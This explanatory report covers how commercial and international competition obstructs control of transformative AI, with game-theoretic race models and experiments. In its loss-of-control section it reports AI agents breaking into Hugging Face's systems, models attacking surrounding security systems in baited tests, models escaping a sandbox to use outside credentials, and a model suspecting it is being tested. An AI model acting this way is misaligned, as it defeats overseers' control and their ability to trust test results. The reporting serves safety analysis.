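# Economic Competition and Weak Global Governance as Obstacles to Controlling Transformative AI

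## What would controlling transformative AI involve?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it even though they say it could cause a catastrophe. Part of the difficulty of controlling it is technical, since nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable system will behave as its makers intend. The rest comes from competition, because a company or country that slows down for safety may lose ground to one that does not, and no authority can make them all slow down at once.

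Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and gave three ways a system could qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that then remakes the world. It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016, for roughly what people cost. Or it could be a surveillance or warfare technology that transforms society directly. None of these requires a machine that matches people at every intellectual task, the usual meaning of "artificial general intelligence". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most readers imagined a smaller change than the definition intended. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they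 changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

No AI system has yet had an effect of that size, so for now control depends on how people handle the systems that lead up to transformative AI. It depends above all on the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

### Misuse and loss of control

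Misuse and loss of control are separate dangers. Misuse means people using AI to do great harm, for instance to make weapons or attack computer networks. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside their developers' control. A developer can reduce misuse by deciding who gets access to a model, but restricting access doesn't stop a model from breaking out of a test on the developer's own computers.

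Misuse is already a practical concern. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

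OpenAI graded its own model here, and it mostly measured raw ability, which is more than an ordinary customer can reach. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. In November OpenAI gave the Critical rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, and offered it only to vetted customers. CNA, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, reported OpenAI's claim that the model had helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI also sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, so a simple ban on such models would also deprive defenders of some help.

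Anthropic, a rival developer, made its own disclosure about chemical and biological weapons in June 2026. It had released a new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons of catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon of that kind. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though it said the CB-2 judgement was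 much less clear than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design protection for crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one, and graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was small, however, and the plans existed only on paper. Anthropic's testers also found the model weak at original ideas. The company's September *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the same verdict of CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reached that verdict again in November for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what result would have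 changed it.

CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). But refusing customers does not prevent all misuse. Anthropic conceded in June that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Some of the risk of misuse therefore begins when a developer trains the model, before it has any customers.

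The evidence on loss of control is harder to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine human oversight, tend to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. It would not require malice from anyone, because training rewards a measurable stand-in for what developers want, and a model can learn the wrong lesson from it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

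Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such an outcome. They also reported deep disagreement among experts. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem. Results from 2026 don't settle this, but they show models overstepping their limits. In July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built baited tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did.

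Anthropic saw a similar fall when it ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is real progress, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, which makes its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

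### Whose restraint would it take?

Frontier developers decide what to train, how fast, and when to release it. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China DeepSeek and Alibaba. Investors decide whether the developers can afford it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and on the trend since 2020 the largest training runs will cost more than a billion by 2027. The governments of the United States and China matter most among states, because the companies under their jurisdiction produce most of the leading models. Of the models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. (That is a count of models and not a measure of how good they were.)

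Open-weight models are harder to control because their trained parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A publisher of weights can do neither, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. One publisher's release can therefore undo the precautions of every developer that kept a comparable model closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the problem as a shared international interest because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse a release.

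Chip makers belong on the list because capability depends heavily on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models a common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would take

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

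A training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 475 years on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and about 17 days on ten thousand such chips. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model must therefore obtain specialised chips in very large numbers.

Few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, for Nvidia and several of its competitors. TSMC relies on lithography machines to print the circuits, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced kind. The industry is this concentrated because a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, the know-how takes decades to build up, and only a producer with enormous sales can recover its investment before the next generation of chips arrives. China has its own chip makers, but export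 controls prevent them from buying ASML's most advanced machines.

A government that wanted to slow AI development could count or withhold chips at a few places, but it would have no comparable way to control ideas and software. That is why some rules set their thresholds in training compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that this measure has weakened somewhat, because developers can now also improve a model's performance by using more compute when it answers a question.

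### Why restraint is hard: two games

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Suppose releasing a model three months early gains a company 10 but adds 30 of expected harm, of which only 1 falls on the company. The early release leaves the company 9 better off and society as a whole 20 worse off. These numbers are invented, but Bengio and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI, where many potential harms fall on third parties, so developers may have too little reason to spend money on preventing them. A monopolist would make the same choice, because nothing in the example depends on having a competitor.

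Competition adds a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals, A and B, which may be companies or countries, each choose between caution and racing. Racing means developing at full speed, and less safely, to keep a rival from getting ahead. Higher numbers are better.

| | B is cautious | B races |
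|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from caution and 2 from racing. A gets one point more by racing in either case, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 each they would get from mutual caution. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual caution is not an equilibrium, because either side could go from 3 to 4 by racing. Even if A were certain that B would be cautious, A would still do better by racing, so trust doesn't solve the problem.

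If racing alone gives either player 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing. When B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and 2 from racing, so caution is better. When B races, A still gets 2 from racing and 1 from caution, so racing is better. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident the other will also hold back.

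If A thinks that B will be cautious with probability *p*, then with these numbers caution is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A on average. Racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A does better on average by being cautious when *p* is more than one half.

Several things could lower the racer's payoff from 4 to 2. A government could fine the racer or cut off its chips. The racer might also come to believe that a rushed system would harm the racer itself, in which case the payoff was never really 4. The table simplifies a great deal, since there are more than two rivals, they choose repeatedly, and they act on guesses about the payoffs.

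### Firm, state and international agreement

A firm can restrain itself. Many developers have a frontier safety framework, their own published rules for which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A firm can also practise pacing, which means holding capability growth to a speed that safety research and institutions can match. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. A firm needs no one's permission to restrain itself, so it can start quickly. But a firm that holds back alone gets the payoff of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and it can rewrite the rules it set for itself.

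A state can change the payoffs for every firm in its jurisdiction through licences, safety audits, or liability for harm. That could turn a race among domestic companies into an assurance game, but it may not stop a race with foreign rivals. If the lone racer's payoff falls to 2 for a domestic firm, A, but stays at 4 for a foreign firm, B, then B still races whatever A does. A's best reply is to race as well, so mutual racing is again the only equilibrium. Firms may also move to wherever the rules are weakest.

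An international agreement could change the payoffs on both sides of a border. The most far-reaching version is a halt agreement, a treaty that forbids AI development beyond a set limit until agreed safety conditions are met. Agreements among states also have drawbacks. They constrain national sovereignty, leave less room for countries to try different rules, and can take years to negotiate. They also depend on verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. In the assurance game, the purpose of verification is to give each side good reason to believe that the probability of the other being cautious is above one half.

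## Why would developers who fear the technology keep building it?

The prisoner's dilemma gives each rival only two choices, caution or racing, but real developers can give up caution a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presented an early and influential model of how much caution they might give up. No team in the model wants a disaster, yet under some conditions the winner takes almost no precautions.

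### How small concessions add up

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

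A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the leader's chance of success times the value the follower puts on it. Overtaking pays if

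*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, and never more than 1. If its safety level were above *d*/*e*, the follower would gain by undercutting it.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* = 1, it can set its safety level *s* no higher than 0.3 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose *s* = 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and would prefer that to a rival's victory, which it values at nothing. With the same technology and lead but less hostility between the teams (*e* = 0.5), the leader can choose *s* = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

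Developers who fear a disaster can still end up here in the model, which already includes their fear as part of *e*. In an invented example, each team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −900. On a scale where a disaster is 0 and a team's own success is 1, the rival's success is worth 0.9, so *e* is only 0.1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then be completely safe. A leader that is only 0.02 ahead can maintain a safety level of just 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster, even though both teams consider a disaster ten times as great a loss as a rival's victory. Each time the follower undercuts the leader, it gives up only slightly more than 0.02 of safety, which seems worthwhile. The leader then has to match it, in what Armstrong and colleagues call a ratchet.

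So fear helps a great deal when one team is well ahead, much less in a close race, and less still if each developer counts only its own losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a contest between two developers who must decide when to deploy a dangerous AI. Ruin would harm both equally, so the total harm is twice what either one takes into account. Both deploy earlier than would be best for the pair, even though each considers the danger to itself.

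### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, differences in ability usually decide the race and a team gains little by skimping. When *μ* is close to zero, risk-taking decides it, and teams take no precautions at all. The number of teams and their knowledge of each other also matter. For *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

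| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, since the leader is likely to have a closer rival. They make it safer only when each team knows just its own capability and *μ* is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

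In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell how close the race is has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were nearly that ignorant, since they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. This is less true now that developers can test one another's released models. Depending on the conditions, teams that know only their own capability can be more or less dangerous than teams that know everyone's. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

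Secrecy is not necessarily good policy. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), found that revealing rivals' capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but gives them more reason to cut corners if they discover they are close. Public knowledge can also keep a team from starting a dangerous race in the mistaken belief that it is behind. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust, and trust could lower *e*.

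### People in a laboratory race

The model assumes that players calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put real people into a similar race. Pairs of online participants played companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

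A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 0.2 chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

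These rules make a small edge very valuable. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize instead of half. Even at the 90% maximum, that one choice brings only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. If both players always choose Unsafe, however, each can expect only about 7. The group with the 10% maximum did not face this dilemma, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

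Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, had no detectable effect on how they played, though the researchers had predicted that it would. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others, but the difference was modest.

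The rival's last move did predict behaviour. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. The analysis was exploratory and shows only an association, because each player's moves depend on everything that has happened before. The result held across several versions of the analysis.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant (p = 0.048) only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Theory also does not imply that whoever is behind will always gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy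 a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models as players, using the same rules and risk levels. The team included both of the original experimenters. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

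| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Its choice at the lowest level is reasonable, since players lose nothing by both choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%. GPT-5-nano's choices barely changed with the risk level. Human participants varied far more than the runs of any one model, so a model whose average is close to the human average, as GPT-5.4-nano's is, hasn't necessarily reproduced human behaviour.

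There is also some doubt about whether the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37.0% of the time and the expected payoffs only 16.7% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the comparison. They also found that describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer who asked such a model for advice could get very different answers depending on how the developer described itself.

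Races with three to five players provided little evidence for or against the prediction that more teams mean more danger. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe choices was 16.2% with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. Each combination of model, risk level and group size was tested in only ten races, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

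The human experiment shows that people often match a rival's risk-taking, and that a race can become unsafe without unusually reckless players. But none of these percentages is an estimate of how often companies neglect safety. The players had no customers, boards or regulators, and the human participants were playing for a few pounds. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real catastrophe could also hit rivals and the public. Everyone in the human experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

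Role-playing exercises are more realistic but somewhat less rigorous. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reported that good outcomes in their games almost always required coordination between players with strong incentives to compete, whether those players represented companies or nations. One of the most common events was the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets. Such theft can shrink a leader's advantage and, if Armstrong and colleagues are right, leave it less room for safety precautions. These findings are the organisers' impressions, though, and the players' assumptions about AI shaped what happened in the games.

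### What the original model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level once. Real developers choose repeatedly and can punish or reward each other along the way. Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *To regulate or not* (2019), spread the race over many rounds, in which safe teams pay a cost and move more slowly. Repetition can make restraint stable. When Fernández Domingos and Han reduced their own game to four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at the 90% risk level was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies started with Unsafe. The actual participants at 90% still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so an available equilibrium doesn't guarantee that people will find it. (Fudenberg and Koh, in a 2026 model, let two firms choose how fast to advance as the safe limit rises.)

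A more basic complaint is that the model treats safety only as a handicap. In an *ai arms race* thread on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected to Armstrong that an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world. Customers may also avoid a product they consider dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues gave unsafe developers some chance of being exposed and earning nothing from that round's product. With the round payoffs of the laboratory race, and leaving the final prize aside, the chance of exposure would have to exceed about 58% before Unsafe earned less than Safe against a Safe rival. That is a high threshold, and a large final prize would raise it further.

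This objection seems right for faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for dangers that appear only in more capable systems or that affect people who never bought the product. Later work also still assumes a trade-off between safety and capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning, but it still treats safety as reducing capability.

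*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes the assumption of a single winner. In its model, arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it, and a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. When three labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

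When Gan makes the prize depend half as much on arriving early, the labs still race, but the chance of catastrophe drops to 49%. It is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. So a race can be dangerous even without a single guaranteed winner. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed how much computing power racing labs devote to research.

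Gan also separates the reasons for racing. A lab in the three-way race will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least 0.083. Labs acting as one would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Of the racing lab's 0.083, impatience accounts for 0.0025 and the danger the lab imposes on the others accounts for 0.005. The other 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. That figure is large partly because Gan set the strength of the contest to reproduce the assumed speed. The contest matters less if the danger is smaller.

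Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race. If every lab in the model had to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the 6% under a common rule on speed.

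A lab that slows down alone out of fear also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals may not follow. If one of three evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the other two also slow a little when the winner's prize is more than three times what each lab would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

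## When is mutual restraint in the rivals' own interest?

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this to mean that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. This is an assurance game, in which trust can be enough to secure mutual restraint. But a promise to stop if everyone else stops is easy to make, so it is worth working out when a self-interested firm would keep it.

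### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability safety researchers and institutions can handle so far, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur at a hazard rate *λ*, where a rate of 0.10 a year means a chance of nearly 10% a year.

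A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability increases. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when they advance together, though a firm gains more by advancing alone. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is flat, meaning it is the same however far above they go. If both pace, they advance at speed *g* without risk, and the value of each firm, in multiples of its current annual profit, is

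1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If both race, profits grow faster but the hazard acts like extra discounting, and each firm is worth

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

With the invented values *r* = 0.15, *α* − *β* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. Racing is worth 1/0.07, or about 14.3, if the hazard is 0.02, but only 1/0.15, or about 6.7, if it is 0.10.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose together, but not whether either would break away. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cut-offs to determine that. Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.05 here. Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. This second cut-off depends on *α* itself, so the example needs a further assumption. If *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.15.

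| Annual hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Only pacing |

If *α* were 0.15 and *β* were 0.05, the joint values would be the same, but the upper cut-off would drop to 0.075, and pacing would be the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10.

The lower cut-off matches the joint comparison because rivals react at once. A firm that speeds up gains no lasting lead, since its rival sees this and speeds up too. Breaking away therefore turns joint pacing into joint racing, which benefits the firm only if joint racing is worth more. In that case, no promise or threat can sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races forever from a level start gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

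The upper cut-off concerns a firm whose rival always races. If that firm is ahead, it can avoid the risk for a while by staying at the threshold, but its rival catches up. Each unit of capability it forgoes costs it *α* in profit growth. If both firms hold back, each loses only *α* − *β* per unit, because it also avoids the damage from its rival's progress. The gap between the two cut-offs is (1 − *g*)*β*, so the more one firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of risks at which both would be better off pacing but may stay stuck racing.

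A small difference in payoff can be enough to keep rivals racing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival could pace until the rival catches up and then race again. This would be worth 0.3396 to the firm, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately, so it races.

The amount of restraint that suits the firms may still leave the public in danger. At a hazard of 0.02, ten years of racing carry an 18% chance of disaster, yet both firms prefer racing to pacing because, in the model, they lose only their own future profits if disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses.

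Faster safety progress favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes worth 14.3, the same as racing at a hazard of 0.02, so pacing becomes an equilibrium even at that low risk. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience helps only when the hazard grows as capability moves further above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later. But when the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

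Whether restraint is in the firms' interest also depends on where they start, because firms already above the threshold stay exposed to the hazard during a pause. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.10, two level firms following the pacing strategy would wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 3.2 years, and would otherwise keep racing. An industry that wants to pace therefore has reason to begin before capability gets far ahead of safety.

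All this assumes that both firms know where the threshold is, how fast it moves, and how dangerous it is to cross. Nobody can measure these things for real AI systems.

### States competing for superintelligence

Competition between states may be harsher because a state may fear that losing means domination by its rival. Three papers apply game theory to this case and reach different conclusions.

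In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is self-defeating if its advocates' assumptions are correct. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If the advantage would be decisive, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower's forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. And whoever controlled it at home would hold more power than a democracy's checks could contain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to, so states could avoid the race by verifying one another's restraint.

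This is a good reply to someone who expects a sudden, decisive advantage, but it has less force against a government that expects gradual gains and wants to keep a general technological lead. Katzke and Futerman say that such a policy need not include a race to superintelligence, but rivals may not be able to distinguish it from one that does. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument shows that the dangers grow with the advantage, but not that they outweigh it. The danger to democracy may not deter a leader who expects to be the one in control.

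In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and loss of control does harm of size *C* to both states. In a winner-takes-all race, a state gets 0 if its rival wins safely. The table gives the values of *C* above which pausing is the better choice, calculated from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states.

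| Type of race | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, speed matters a great deal | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, speed matters less | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser gets 0.3, speed matters a great deal | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |

A state that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time in the first row and 68% in the second, a difference the paper attributes to uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Both states race if *C* is below the first cut-off, and both pause if it is above the second. Between the cut-offs, they are in an assurance game. The cut-offs also depend on the 15% risk from racing, which the paper bases on surveys of experts. If that risk were 5%, the first figure in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

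Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other conditions as in the first row. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because its advantage is large enough to allow caution, while the laggard races because it has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk.

These cut-offs are fairly easy to meet. Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction would probably put *C* well above 1.6. But a state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so pausing here means slow, safe development that eventually produces a superintelligence. A permanent ban would give up the prize altogether, and these figures don't show whether states would accept one.

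*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker result, which is that the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter at all. Suppose an AI is worth *V* to the developer that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I* and goes safely with probability *π*. If it goes wrong, both suffer a loss of *D*. Deploying first is worth

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

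and letting the rival deploy is worth

−(1 − *π*)*D*.

Both expressions include the same expected loss, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*.

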